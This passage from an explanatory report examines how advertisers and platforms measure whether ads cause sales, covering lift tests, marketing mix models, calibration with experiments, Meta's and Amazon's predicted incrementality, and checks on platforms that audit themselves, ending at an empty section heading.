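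Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* recommends aiming for 90% certainty and describes results between 50% and 90% as "directional". Fifty percent is a very low standard for an audit, because without a prior, a useless campaign would have about an even chance of exceeding it through luck. According to Google's explanation of the method, results appear in the reporting tab only if certainty is above 50%. An advertiser may therefore see encouraging results from some useless campaigns and no results from the others.

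Google helps advertisers judge a test before they pay for it. Its planning tool estimates the certainty they are likely to reach and suggests a larger budget if that is below 90%. For regional tests, Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on geography* describes a minimum detectable return, the smallest return on ad spend that the test has a high chance of detecting. An advertiser can compare that figure with the return it needs to make a profit. A test that can detect only very high returns is of little use for finding ordinary waste.

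Privacy protections can make small tests even less precise. Some systems add random noise to the totals they report, and *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) shows how this raises the smallest detectable effect. A fixed amount of noise has little effect on a total from millions of people, but it can greatly distort a total from a small group of customers.

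### The cost of withholding ads that work

A holdout costs the most when the optimizer is working well. In the typical campaign with a 25% ROI, each person who sees the ads brings in $0.175 of profit before the $0.14 cost of the ads. Holding that person out costs the retailer $0.035, which adds up to $35,000 for a million people or $630,000 for 18 million. If the ads lose money, as the shoe shop's did, a holdout saves money.

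A smaller holdout gives up fewer sales but makes the comparison less precise. An experiment with 18 million people in each group has 36 million in total. To get the same precision with a 10% holdout, the retailer would need 100 million people. Google advises advertisers with small holdouts to run longer tests for this reason.

According to Google, most advertisers run only one or two of these studies a year. An optimizer that starts performing worse soon after a test could therefore waste money for months before anyone checks again. More frequent tests would shorten that delay, but if the advertiser splits the same number of people among them, each test will detect only larger failures.

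The cost is easier to justify when the result will guide much more spending than the test involves. If the retailer repeats its $140,000 campaign every month, it spends about $1.7 million a year, so giving up $35,000 of profit once is reasonable for a 75% chance of discovering that the ads do nothing. But a test of that size would probably not show whether the ads earn 25% or just break even, so it isn't worth $35,000 for that purpose.

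## What can a model of total spending and sales show?

An advertiser that cannot afford another experiment can still fit a marketing mix model (MMM) to its own records of weekly sales and spending.

Runge, Skokan and Zhou (2024), in *Packaging Up Media Mix Modeling*, trace the term "marketing mix" to 1949. They link the recent revival of media mix models to privacy measures such as Apple's 2021 limits on app tracking, which made it harder to follow individuals from an ad to a purchase.

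### The parts of the model

A simple model for the shoe shop looks like this:

sales in week *t* = baseline + season + price + effect of each channel + noise

The baseline is what the shop would sell in an ordinary week without advertising. The season term covers patterns that repeat every year, and the price term covers discounts and changes in price relative to competitors.

Heusch (2026), in *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend*, gives these parts values for an invented retailer. Its baseline sales are €2 million a week, and the largest seasonal wave moves them up or down by 15%. If its prices rise 10% relative to its competitors', sales fall by about 8% (1.1^−0.9 ≈ 0.92). A 40% discount during its Cyber week sale multiplies sales by about 2.3.

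The advertising terms are harder, because an ad can influence purchases for weeks. Modelers call this carryover, and they represent it with a running total called adstock. In the most common version, geometric adstock, a fixed share of last week's total carries over to this week:

A₍t₎ = x₍t₎ + α × A₍t−1₎

Here x₍t₎ is spending in week *t*, A₍t₎ is adstock, and α is the share that carries over. Meta's *Key Features*, a guide to its free modeling package Robyn, gives typical weekly values of α as 0.3 to 0.8 for television, 0.1 to 0.4 for print, radio and outdoor ads, and 0 to 0.3 for digital ads. Meta calls these figures anecdotal. Other versions of adstock let the effect peak some weeks after the ad, which may suit expensive products such as cars.

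Advertising also has diminishing returns, or saturation: the tenth ad usually does less than the first. The Hill function turns adstock into a number between 0 and 1:

H(A) = Aˢ ÷ (Kˢ + Aˢ)

K is the adstock at which the ads have half their maximum effect, and *s* sets the shape of the curve. The sales the ads cause in a week equal H times the most the channel could add to a week's sales.

Suppose half of the shop's adstock carries over each week, K is $10,000, *s* is 1, and the ads could add at most $20,000 a week. The shop spends $10,000 in each of two weeks and then stops.

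| Week | Spending | Adstock | H | Sales from ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0.50 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 0.60 | $12,000 |
| 3 | $0 | $7,500 | 0.43 | $8,571 |
| 4 | $0 | $3,750 | 0.27 | $5,455 |

Adstock in week 2 is the new $10,000 plus half of the previous $10,000. This is 50% higher than in week 1, but sales from ads are only 20% higher. The ads keep producing sales after the spending stops, and eventually bring in a total of about $42,700, or $2.14 per dollar spent.

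If *s* were 3, the curve would be S-shaped and small budgets would have very little effect. At an adstock of $5,000, H would be 0.11 instead of 0.33.

The curve also shows the difference between the average return and the return on the next dollar. If the shop spent $10,000 every week, adstock would settle at $20,000 and the ads would bring in about $13,300 a week, or $1.33 per dollar. But spending one more dollar a week would bring in only 44 cents more. A manager who looked only at the average might increase a budget that was already too large.

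The shop knows its spending and sales but not α, K, *s* or the maximum effect, so a computer searches for the values that make the model's predictions match past sales. To estimate a channel's return on ad spend (ROAS), the analyst sets that channel's spending to zero in the fitted model, predicts sales again, and divides the difference between the two predictions by what the channel cost. Sales without the channel's ads are therefore a prediction, whereas in an experiment the shop observes real people or regions without the ads.

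### What an overseer gains

A mix model measures all channels on one scale, which a platform's own lift test cannot do. The model uses weekly totals, so it needs no personal data. Like a geo experiment, it uses the shop's own sales figures instead of the sales that platforms credit to themselves. The shop can also update the model every month, while an experiment covers only the weeks it runs.

Weekly totals provide little data for such a complicated question. PPC Land reports an example from Google's guidance for Meridian, its free modeling package, in which a model with 12 channels has 26 quantities to estimate. Two years of weekly data provide only four observations for each, which Google considers too few. Splitting the data by region helps a great deal. With 105 regions, three years of weekly data give 16,380 observations, although regions that share national trends do not provide fully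 independent evidence.

Google also advises against modeling individual campaigns, because their abrupt starts and stops interfere with the estimate of carryover. So a mix model can help the shop judge paid search as a whole, but it is not well suited to finding the one campaign that wastes money. The shop would probably have to model a Performance Max campaign as one channel, because the campaign has a single budget.

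### Spending follows expected demand

The shop advertises most in December, when demand is higher. If a model does not fully account for that extra demand, its estimate of the ads' effect includes sales that would have happened anyway, as the estimates from eBay's regressions did.

Heusch, who works for the online retailer Zalando, built several causes of the problem into the invented retailer's data. Managers raise budgets after a good quarter and concentrate television ads before Christmas and in early summer. They also spend more before planned promotions. Weekly spending on Meta ads averages €73,300 when a promotion is due within three weeks, compared with €40,900 at other times. An automated bidding system increases spending on paid search after a strong week.

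Heusch (2026), in *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments*, then fitted a standard mix model to three years of these data, with only the imperfect records of prices and promotions that a real analyst might have. The model estimated that paid search brought in €10.66 per euro spent, but the true figure was €4.20. When Heusch supplied the true values of every hidden influence on demand, the estimate was still €8.45, with a 90% interval from €6.97 to €9.82.

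Heusch gives two explanations for the remaining error. The bidding system reacts to random changes in sales that no control variable captures, and the model adds influences on demand that actually multiply one another. The second is probably more important, because the random part of sales is independent from week to week in these data and the bidding system reacts only to past weeks, so its reaction should not by itself create a large bias. If so, a model that multiplies the influences might do better than Heusch's results suggest.

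The size of the error depends on how Heusch designed the data, so it is not an estimate of the error in real companies' models. But the mechanism is realistic, and it poses a problem for an overseer because a bidding system that spends more when people are ready to buy helps create the correlation that makes its ads look effective.

The model also has trouble separating the effects of channels whose spending rises and falls together. If the shop always spends twice as much on Google as on Meta, its records cannot show which of them produced the sales. Robyn uses ridge regression, which makes the estimates more stable by penalizing large ones, but this tends to spread the credit across both channels even if only one of them produced the sales.

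### Saturated or worn out?

A mix model can also go wrong even when spending is unrelated to hidden demand. Suppose the shop gradually doubles its weekly budget from $10,000 to $20,000 over a year, and weekly sales from ads rise from $20,000 to $30,000, so the return per dollar falls from $2.00 to $1.50. The audience may be saturated, or people may have tired of the ads.

If the shop keeps 60 cents of each sales dollar before ad costs, it now loses $2,000 a week. If the cause is saturation, going back to spending $10,000 on ads would return sales to $20,000 and yield a $2,000 profit. If the ads have worn out, spending $10,000 would bring in only $15,000 of sales and the shop would still lose $1,000, so it should stop running them. The records fit both explanations perfectly, because the shop never spent the same amount at two different times.

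In *Your MMM is Broken*, Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina (2024) studied how often this happens. They compared two models. In one, the effect of ads depends only on the amount spent. In the other, each dollar has the same effect at any budget, but that effect changes over time. They simulated 100 datasets under each of 2,187 combinations of conditions and checked which model better predicted 10 held-out periods.

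Without carryover, for 27% to 46% of the combinations, the wrong model did at least as well as the right one in more than a quarter of the datasets. The percentage depended on how the researchers generated the data. With strong carryover, the range was 30% to 47%. PPC Land cites up to 99%, but that counts every combination in which the wrong model did as well even once in 100 attempts, which could easily happen by luck.

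Dew and colleagues found the same ambiguity in six real datasets, including sales of chocolate, pet food, coffee and beer. For a coffee brand, the recommended budget for one week put 15% into digital ads under both models. Under the saturation model, 50% went to national television and 35% to local television, while under the other model all of the remaining 85% went to national television. Following the other model's budget would lose $227,000 in sales over 14 weeks if the saturation model was right, compared with $61,000 for following the saturation model's budget if the other model was right.

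Those costs are the models' predictions, since nobody tried the two budgets. Dew and colleagues also used a very flexible saturation curve, which showed the total effect of national television falling once spending passed a certain level. The more conventional Hill curve can flatten but cannot fall, so a model that used it might have made predictions closer to its rival's.

As a remedy, they suggest a "seesaw" test, in which the advertiser alternates between periods of high and low spending. If the shop's audience is saturated, sales should return to the same two levels each time. In simulations, a few periods were enough to tell the models apart. Strong carryover makes the test less effective because last week's ads still affect this week's sales, which reduces the difference between high and low weeks.

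### Nearly the same fit, very different returns

Analysts often choose between models by R², the share of the variation in sales that a model accounts for. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (Chen and Lim, 2026) tests whether the model with the highest R² also gives the most accurate estimates of advertising returns. Chen and Lim work for the measurement firm Measured, which could benefit from a finding that advertisers need experiments.

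One simulation generated four years of sales in eight locations, with known returns for six channels. Four models were fitted to the first three years and tested on the fourth. They differed only in their saturation curve, which was either a Hill curve or the similar Weibull curve, each with or without an S-shape.

The correct model had an R² of 0.99477, and one of the wrong models fit slightly better, at 0.99480. But the wrong model's average error in ROAS was 0.614, which is 1.47 times the correct model's 0.419. In 32 of 160 similar datasets, the best-fitting model did not give the most accurate returns. The dataset described here had the median error ratio among those 32, so Chen and Lim's example is not an extreme one.

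They repeated the exercise under harder conditions. Picking at random from the four models would find the most accurate one 25% of the time.

| Conditions | How often the best fit gave the most accurate ROAS | Its average error, relative to the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of carryover, little noise | 76% | 1.15 |
| Correct type of carryover, high noise | 52% | 1.30 |
| Wrong shape of carryover | 35% | 1.30 |
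| Carryover left out | 33% | 1.03 |

All four models in the bottom row were bad, which is the only reason the row looks harmless. Their average error was about 7.6 without carryover, compared with 0.4 when the models included it. R² also fell, from 0.995 to 0.658, so fit is useful for detecting a seriously incomplete model. It is much less useful for choosing between models that predict sales almost equally well.

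In Chen and Lim's simulations, the best-fitting model gave the most accurate estimates of returns in 82% of datasets when spending in different channels was uncorrelated, and still did so in 75% when the correlation was 0.9. However, the simulated spending was random, so it never followed demand as it does in a real company.

They then used three years of data from two real advertisers that had turned off ads in some regions to measure the ads' effects. The second advertiser used six channels and ran eight experiments on two of them. The returns below are extra conversions per $1,000 spent.

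| Saturation curve | R² | Search | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, no S-shape | 0.752 | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| Hill, S-shaped | 0.774 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| Weibull, no S-shape | 0.753 | 18.7 | 11.9 |
| Weibull, S-shaped | 0.770 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Experiments | | 8.1 | 5.7 |

The best-fitting model missed the experimental results by an average of 298%. The S-shaped Weibull model came closest, with an average error of 59%, but it wrongly showed search as almost worthless. The experiments found that search produced more conversions per dollar than social. The two models that ranked the channels correctly had larger average errors.

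The first advertiser had ten channels and ran 16 experiments on four of them. The four models fit its data about equally well, with R² between 0.979 and 0.986. The best-fitting model differed from the experiments by an average of 115%, compared with 85% for the model closest to them. Measured in conversions, the two were about equally wrong. All four models estimated that online video had no effect, while the experiments found 11.8 conversions per $1,000. The models also overstated the return on one kind of display ad by a factor of about three to five. Chen and Lim think the models may have divided conversions wrongly between channels whose spending rose and fell together.

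These cases are good evidence that models with similar fit can give very different results for real advertisers, but weaker evidence that experiments are a good way to choose a model. Chen and Lim selected the model closest to the experiments and then measured its error against those same experiments, so it was bound to do at least as well as the best-fitting model. A fairer test would use some experiments to choose the model and others to check it.

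For advertisers without experiments, they recommend reporting the range of returns across plausible models. For the second advertiser, that range would be 0.1 to 18.7 conversions per $1,000 of search advertising, too wide to justify either cutting or raising the budget.

### Bringing in the results of experiments

Calibration adjusts a model or guides the choice between models so that the estimates agree better with experiments. The main free packages do this in different ways.

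In Meridian, the analyst supplies a prior for each channel's return. *Media Mix Model Calibration With Bayesian Priors* describes how Google made this easier by rewriting the model to estimate each return directly. Google calls the return ROI, but it is revenue per dollar spent, so 1 means the ads brought in as much revenue as they cost.

The default prior, used when the analyst has no better information, has an average return of 1.83, according to PPC Land. It gives a roughly 59% chance that a channel brings in more revenue than it costs. When the sales data are uninformative, the final estimate will stay close to this prior.

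Since September 2026, Meridian has included a tool that turns experiments into priors. Google's *Set custom ROI priors using past experiments* gives the formula for the prior's standard deviation:

adjusted standard error = standard error × √(1 + spending + age + length)

The three terms increase the uncertainty if the experiment's daily spending differed from the channel's usual level, if the experiment is old, or if it was too short to capture all the carryover. Suppose the shop's experiment found a return of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.4. It ended a year before the latest data and lasted four weeks, and its daily spending was half the channel's usual level. The spending and age terms are each 1, and with the default carryover of 50% a week, the length term is about 0.06. The standard error grows to about 0.70, so the experiment gets about a third of its original weight. The tool also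 raises the estimate to about 2.13 to account for sales that came after the test.

That increase may be too small. The formula assumes that a four-week test captures 94% of the ads' effect, but that is true only of ads shown in the first week. Ads shown in the last week have only one week to affect sales before the test ends. If the test counts sales only while it runs and returns do not diminish, it captures about 77% of the total effect.

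The tool also assumes by default that the return is above zero. If an experiment estimated a return of zero with a standard error of 0.4, that assumption alone would turn the result into a prior with an average return of about 0.3. An analyst who wants to detect useless or harmful ads can supply a starting prior that allows negative returns.

Google acknowledges that there is no single formula for translating an experiment into a prior. For example, a mix model estimates the return compared with spending nothing, while some experiments only reduce spending.

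Robyn tries thousands of combinations of carryover and saturation values and scores each model on up to three objectives. The first is how well the model predicts sales. The second, used when the analyst supplies experiments, is how closely the model matches their results. The third, which Meta calls the "business error", is the gap between each channel's share of spending and its share of the sales caused by advertising. Robyn keeps the models that no other model beats on every objective, and the analyst chooses among them.

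The business error is a poor objective for an audit. Meta considers a model implausible if, for example, it credits a channel that receives 90% of the budget with only 10% of the effect. But an overseer may be looking for that kind of result. eBay's search ads were expensive and did very little, and a model that showed this would score badly on the business error. Meta acknowledges that the measure is controversial and says it helps to rule out extreme results.

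According to Heusch, who proposes a competing method, the community project PyMC-Marketing treats each experiment as evidence about the saturation curve. In the shoe shop example, raising adstock from $10,000 to $20,000 increases weekly sales by about $3,300. If a lift test found that increase, the software would give more weight to curves that reproduce it. Tests at several spending levels can show how quickly returns diminish, but not how long an ad's effect lasts.

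Heusch's method uses the weekly results of a geo experiment instead of a single total. It subtracts sales in the regions without ads from sales in the regions with them. Seasons, prices and other channels affect both groups, so they should cancel out, leaving an equation that contains only the tested channel:

sales gap = maximum effect × (saturation with ads − saturation without ads) + noise

Suppose the shop has been spending $10,000 a week on ads and stops in some regions. With the same carryover and Hill curve as before, and each group's sales scaled up to the whole country, the gap in weekly sales between regions with and without ads would be about $3,300 in the first week, then $6,700, $9,300 and $11,100 in the next three. If nothing carried over, the whole gap would appear in the first week. How fast the gap opens, and how fast it closes when the ads return, therefore shows the carryover.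 Repeating the experiment at other spending levels shows the saturation.

Heusch tried this on the invented retailer, whose paid search ads truly returned €4.20 per euro. Four simulated experiments gave an estimate of €4.14, with a 90% interval from €3.77 to €4.51. The method also estimated a carryover of 0.19, close to the true 0.20, while the standard mix model estimated 0.50. Heusch's method could not reliably predict returns at spending levels outside those tested.

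This was an easy test for the method. Heusch estimated the returns with the same carryover and saturation formulas that had generated the data. The two groups of regions were copies of the same country, apart from the tested ads and a small amount of noise. Real groups of regions are less alike, as eBay found in Germany, and travel and local events can distort the comparison. The method is a promising way to learn more from experiments that companies already run, but nobody has yet shown that it works on data from a real experiment.

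### When the experiment is too imprecise

An experiment can be less reliable than the model it is supposed to correct. Chen and Lim simulated this by adding random errors to the experimental results and choosing the model that came closest to those altered results. The table shows that model's average error in ROAS as a multiple of the best-fitting model's error. A figure below 1 means that the experiments led to a better choice than choosing by fit.

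| Conditions | Standard error 10% of the return | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of carryover, little noise | 1.09 | 1.69 | 2.93 |
| Correct type of carryover, high noise | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Wrong shape of carryover | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

When the sales data were clear and the models included the right kind of carryover, even precise experiments led to slightly worse choices than R² did. Experiments helped when sales were noisy or the models had the wrong kind of carryover, but they helped much less if their standard errors were large. These simulations assume an unbiased experiment on every channel, which few advertisers have.

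A standard error of 25% is realistic. The median experiment that Lewis and Rao analyzed had a 95% confidence interval for the return on ads that was over 100 percentage points wide, so its standard error was about a quarter of the return from ads that broke even. The two advertisers in Chen and Lim's study had smaller standard errors, from 5% to 19%, because they had combined several experiments on each channel.

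Chen and Lim conclude that if one model predicts sales much better than another, and the experiment is so imprecise that its interval includes both models' estimated returns, the advertiser should keep the better-fitting model. If the models fit almost equally well, a precise experiment is the better guide. Meridian partly accounts for precision automatically, since a less precise experiment produces a wider prior, which has less influence on the result.

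Even an imprecise experiment can show that a model is badly wrong. The interval for eBay's search ads was too wide to distinguish between models that estimated an ROI of −80% and −40%, but it clearly ruled out the regression estimate of 4,173%. When the gap is that large, a different saturation curve is unlikely to close it, and the analyst needs to look for something that all the models have left out.

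## Can a few experiments vouch for campaigns that were never tested?

An advertiser that calibrates a mix model has only its own experiments. A platform such as Meta has thousands, run by many advertisers, and could use them to estimate the effect of a campaign that had no holdout group. Gordon and colleagues call this method Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE).

PIE treats each past experiment as one training example. The experiment measures how many extra conversions the ads caused per dollar spent. The platform's records supply facts about the campaign, such as its budget, its audience and the sales attributed to it. A machine-learning model learns how those facts relate to the measured effects and can then predict the effect of an untested campaign from the facts alone.

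### How a biased figure can make a good predictor

The platform has some of these facts before a campaign starts. It gets others, which Gordon and colleagues call post-determined features, only after the campaign has run. These include the share of people who saw the ads, the number who bought something, and last-click sales.

Without an experiment, an analyst can't use last-click sales to measure how many sales the ads caused, because people who were already likely to buy click more. Controlling for clicks creates a different error, because a click may be one of the ways an ad produces a sale.

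Neither problem rules out last-click sales as a predictor. Suppose three travel companies have run experiments. Attribution credited their ads with 1,000, 2,000 and 400 sales, and the experiments found that the ads had caused 500, 1,000 and 200. The credited figure is twice the true number each time. If a fourth company has 3,000 credited sales and no experiment, its ads probably caused about 1,500. Because the experiments measured how many sales the ads caused, the credited figure only has to vary consistently with that number.

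Clicks can improve a model's predictions even if clicking has no influence on sales, because they indicate what kind of people saw the ads. When Gordon and colleagues simulated this case, adding clicks and last-click sales to the model raised the R² of its predictions from 0.20 to 0.25.

Purchases by people who saw the ads include those they would have made anyway and those the ads caused. In other simulations, PIE's R² depended heavily on how these two amounts were related across campaigns. When campaigns with more of the first also tended to have more of the second (a correlation of 0.9), R² was 0.89. When the correlation was −0.9, differences in the two amounts largely canceled out in total purchases, and R² fell to 0.02.

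The method needs three assumptions. Running an experiment must not change how the ads reach the people who remain eligible. The tested campaigns must resemble the untested ones, which is doubtful if advertisers decide whether to run a test. And the relation between the facts and the effects must stay the same.

### 2,226 results from Meta

Gordon and colleagues tried PIE on 998 experiments by American advertisers from November 2019 to March 2020, including those in *Close Enough?*. Many of the experiments tracked several outcomes, which gave 2,226 results to predict.

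The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of the results and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had a prediction for every result. Expensive campaigns counted for more in the score.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| PIE with campaign settings and advertiser characteristics | 0.35 |
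| The same, plus total conversions among eligible people | 0.46 |
| The same, plus seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| The same, plus other click windows and the share who saw the ads | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions improve PIE the most, even though they are a poor estimate of the true effect by themselves. They exceeded the true effect by a third on average, but they ranked campaigns in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

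This makes the contrast between 0.88 and 0.19 a little unfair, since it compares a trained model with uncorrected last-click counts. Multiplying every count by one well-chosen factor might have closed much of the gap, but Gordon and colleagues do not report how well that would work. Uncorrected last-click counts had an R² of 0.90 among e-commerce advertisers, but in retail and travel they did worse than assuming every campaign had the average effect. Much of PIE's advantage therefore probably comes from learning that the bias differs between industries.

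PIE's predictors and part of the measured effect come from the same eligible people, but this is a minor technical problem. If that group happened to include unusually many keen buyers, both would rise and PIE would look more accurate than it is. Gordon and colleagues argue that the experiments are too large for this to matter much. The typical split supports them, because the median experiment held out only 10% of people. About nine-tenths of the noise in its result therefore came from the held-out group, which PIE's predictors do not use.

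The researchers also asked whether a manager would make the same decision with PIE as with an experiment. They called a campaign a success if its extra conversions per dollar exceeded a threshold, which they varied from half to one and a half times the median for similar campaigns. A manager using last-click attribution would have made a different decision from one using the experiment in 12–20% of campaigns, depending on the threshold and the type of outcome. With PIE, the figure fell to 8–12%.

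That improvement is much smaller than the one in R², because most campaigns are far enough from the threshold that a rough estimate gives the right answer. Last-click attribution rarely led to rejecting a good campaign but often led to approving a bad one, while PIE led to the two errors about equally often. That difference would matter to an overseer looking for waste. Some of the disagreements also come from error in the experiments, since chance can push a measured effect to the wrong side of the threshold.

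### New advertisers, new months

PIE needs a lot of experiments. Its R² was 0.37 with 50 results, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. A single advertiser could hardly ever collect that many, so in practice only a platform, or a firm that pools tests from many clients, can build such a model.

Accuracy also fell to 0.72 when Gordon and colleagues predicted results for advertisers that were missing from the training data. That figure may be a better guide than 0.88 to how PIE would perform on an untested campaign, because the main test appears to have split the 2,226 results at random. The model could therefore learn from an experiment's page views and then predict the same experiment's purchases. For a new campaign by an advertiser already in the training data, accuracy would probably fall between the two figures.

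A harder test removed a whole type of campaign from the training data. The table compares a model trained on that type with one trained only on other types.

| Campaigns to predict | Trained on the same type | Trained on other types |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| From 2020, using those from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Travel advertisers | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

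The result for small advertisers is the worst, but it rests on only 55 observations. The fall of 21.3 points between years is more troubling because the data cover only four months. The model was trained on data from November and December 2019 and predicted results for the first weeks of 2020. Christmas shopping may explain much of the drop, and if so, the drop would be smaller for a model trained on a full year. The drop still shows that the relation PIE depends on can change within a few months.

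Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold on other platforms, and search advertising is the clearest reason why. People scrolling through Facebook are mostly not shopping, so a click followed by a purchase is fairly good evidence that the ad had some effect. It is weaker evidence in search advertising because, as eBay found, people who search for a product have often already decided to buy it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales*, adds that a business would need a way to keep checking the predictions as markets and targeting change.

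### Amazon's credits and Meta's switch

Amazon uses a version of PIE to divide credit for sales among its ads. Lewis and colleagues describe a database of hundreds of thousands of experiments that covers most of Amazon's advertisers and campaign types. The system learns which mix of attribution methods best predicts the experiments' results, then applies that mix to individual ads.

In their example, a customer sees a brand ad, then a product ad, and buys. Last-touch attribution gives the product ad all the credit, while a machine-learning model gives it 70% and the brand ad 30%. If the experiments favor a mix of 60% last-touch and 40% machine learning, the brand ad gets 12% of the credit (0.4 × 30%) and the product ad gets 88%.

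Amazon reports these credits as shares that always add up to 100%, even if the customer would have bought without seeing either ad. The shares can help an advertiser decide how to split money between kinds of ads, but they can't show whether the ads were worth buying. Lewis and colleagues also give no figures for the system's accuracy.

Besides reporting the credits, Amazon uses them to train the models that allocate advertisers' budgets, so the predicted effect becomes part of the optimizer's score.

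Meta's Incremental Attribution does this openly. When an advertiser turns it on, Meta optimizes for conversions the ads cause rather than all conversions credited to them. For both delivery and reporting, Meta uses what it describes, in a quote published by Social Media Today, as "models that predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad". A Meta vice president told AdExchanger, in *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, that the system was trained on thousands of past campaigns, so Meta does not need to withhold ads from anyone. Gordon and colleagues say Meta developed the system independently, using methods similar to PIE.

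Meta's figures are all favorable. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reported an average improvement of 20% in early tests, and AdExchanger later reported 46% more incremental conversions than in ordinary campaigns. In January, Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) reported a 24% gain from its latest model over standard attribution. The company also said the product had reached an annual rate of several billion dollars seven months after launch. None of the three percentages came with a sample size or an uncertainty interval.

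Haus found less consistent results. Its *Optimizing Meta Ads* reports that the incremental setting did better in only 43% of early head-to-head tests. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) reports that from July 2024 to June 2025, the incremental setting caused 0.80 times as much in sales per dollar as the standard one. In experiments since July 2025, it has caused 1.26 times as much, though Haus adds "at least for now".

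Haus's recent result is useful support for Meta's claim because Haus does not sell Meta's ads, although it does sell tests and benefits if advertisers think they need them. The result indicates that optimizing for a predicted effect can increase the real one. The earlier result is a warning, because for a year the setting meant to generate extra sales produced fewer of them per dollar than the ordinary setting.

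### When the optimizer pursues the prediction

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or systems try to maximize it. A predicted effect is open to this problem because the optimizer gets the same reward for a real extra sale as for one the model wrongly counts as extra.

This could happen at the shoe shop, which has newcomers as well as regular customers who mostly buy without an ad. An experiment on 1,000 people from each group would find that the ad caused 25 of their 135 purchases, or 18.5%. Suppose the platform's model can't distinguish the two groups and applies 18.5% to everyone.

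| | Purchases | Caused by the ad | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 regulars | 105 | 5 | 19 |
| 1,000 newcomers | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 135 | 25 | 25 |

The experiment confirms that the prediction for the campaign is exactly right. But the predicted effect is higher for people who buy more, so the optimizer moves the whole budget to regulars. If it shows the ad to 2,000 of them, the prediction rises from 25 extra purchases to 39, while the true number falls from 25 to 10.

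A real model would use many more facts and would probably learn to tell regulars from newcomers. It would still make errors when people differ in ways its data don't capture, and experiments on whole campaigns are poorly suited to finding those errors. This concern applies to Amazon's system, which learns from the total effects of campaigns and then scores individual ads. Many ways of dividing the credit among people would fit the same totals.

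An optimizer should prefer campaigns with a predicted effect of 30 to campaigns with a predicted effect of 20, if those predicted at 30 really do average 30. But an optimizer that searches through millions of options will tend to select campaigns whose effects the model overestimates. This risk is greatest where the model has few examples to learn from, because its errors are larger there.

Gordon and colleagues did not test whether an optimizer would disturb the relation between campaign facts and ad effects. Their experiments took place years before Meta launched Incremental Attribution, when no system optimized for PIE's predictions. They show that the relation differs between industries and can change within months, and they name a stable relation as a condition of the method. It is an inference, though a well-founded one, that an optimizer would itself disturb the relation, because it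 determines who sees the ads and therefore what a click or a purchase indicates.

The results from Haus do not settle the question either, because they compare the real effects of two settings, and the incremental setting could do better even if its predictions were far too high. A direct test would compare the extra conversions that Meta reports for these campaigns with the number measured with a holdout, and repeat the comparison over time. A growing gap would suggest that the optimizer was exploiting the model's errors.

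### Tests the optimizer cannot choose

The natural safeguard is to keep running experiments on randomly chosen campaigns. Gordon and colleagues suggest a "shadow mode", in which the platform constantly runs small experiments without telling advertisers. They propose it mainly as a source of representative training data, but the same experiments could be used to check whether the optimizer has learned to exploit the predictions.

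For a few experiments to support conclusions about untested campaigns, the tested campaigns should be chosen at random, and the optimizer should have no signal that a campaign is being tested. Otherwise it could deliver those campaigns differently from the rest. The platform should also keep some of the experiments out of the model's training data. A model tends to match results it was trained on, so only results left out of training can show whether its predictions are still right.

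A large platform can afford such a check. In Lewis and Rao's typical retail campaign, an experiment with a million people in each group estimates the ad effect with a standard error of about 30% of that effect. Averaging 100 such experiments reduces the standard error to about 3%, ignoring differences between campaigns. That gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting predictions that are 9% too high on average. If the ads earn a 25% return, withholding them from the control groups would cost the advertisers a total of about $3.5 million in profit, compared with Meta's ad revenue of $58.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

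Gordon and colleagues advise a platform to keep adding recent campaigns and to watch for signs that the data have become stale, but they do not say how often it should refresh its experiments. The evidence suggests that once a year would be too slow. PIE lost accuracy between late 2019 and early 2020, and Haus' comparison reversed from one year to the next. Meta changed its definition of a click on a single day in March 2026, which could alter the meaning of PIE's most useful predictor.

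A reasonable minimum would be to run experiments continuously, compare their results with the predictions each month, and run a new batch whenever the platform retrains the optimizer or changes how it counts conversions. Smaller groups of advertisers would take longer to check. Travel companies supplied about 16% of the results in the Meta data. At 100 experiments a month, about 16 would be on travel, enough to detect predictions about 21% too high. Reaching the 9% standard for travel alone would take around six months, and the optimizer might have changed several times by then.

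An advertiser can't run this program, but it can check its own campaigns. Haus' *Meta's Attribution Overhaul* recommends testing again when Meta changes the signals it learns from. The shoe shop could pause an Incremental Attribution campaign in some regions and compare the sales it loses there with the extra sales Meta reports. If Meta reported 1,500 extra sales and the experiment's interval ran from 600 to 1,400, the shop would have good reason to think the prediction was too high for its customers. It would not know whether the optimizer had exploited an error in the model or the model's training data had included no similar shops.

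## What if the party being audited runs the audit?

The shoe shop can count its own sales in a regional test, but in a lift test it relies on Meta for every step from the random draw to the final result. Meta earns more if that result persuades the shop to keep advertising. A platform could produce a flattering result without falsifying any data, by choosing what counts as revenue or when to stop counting.

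| What the platform controls | How the result could mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in each group | More of the likely buyers are eligible for the ads | Past purchases in each group, or a sham test |
| What counts as a sale, and its value | Tax and shipping inflate revenue | The shop's own orders |
| When counting starts and stops | The test ends on a good day | Dates fixed in advance |
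| How the system behaves during the test | A temporary change makes it look better than usual | A dated log of changes, or a repeat test |
| Which tests it offers | Weak products never face a holdout | A geo experiment |
| Which results it publishes | Only the successes appear | A public list of tests, made before the results are known |

### Checking the draw and the count

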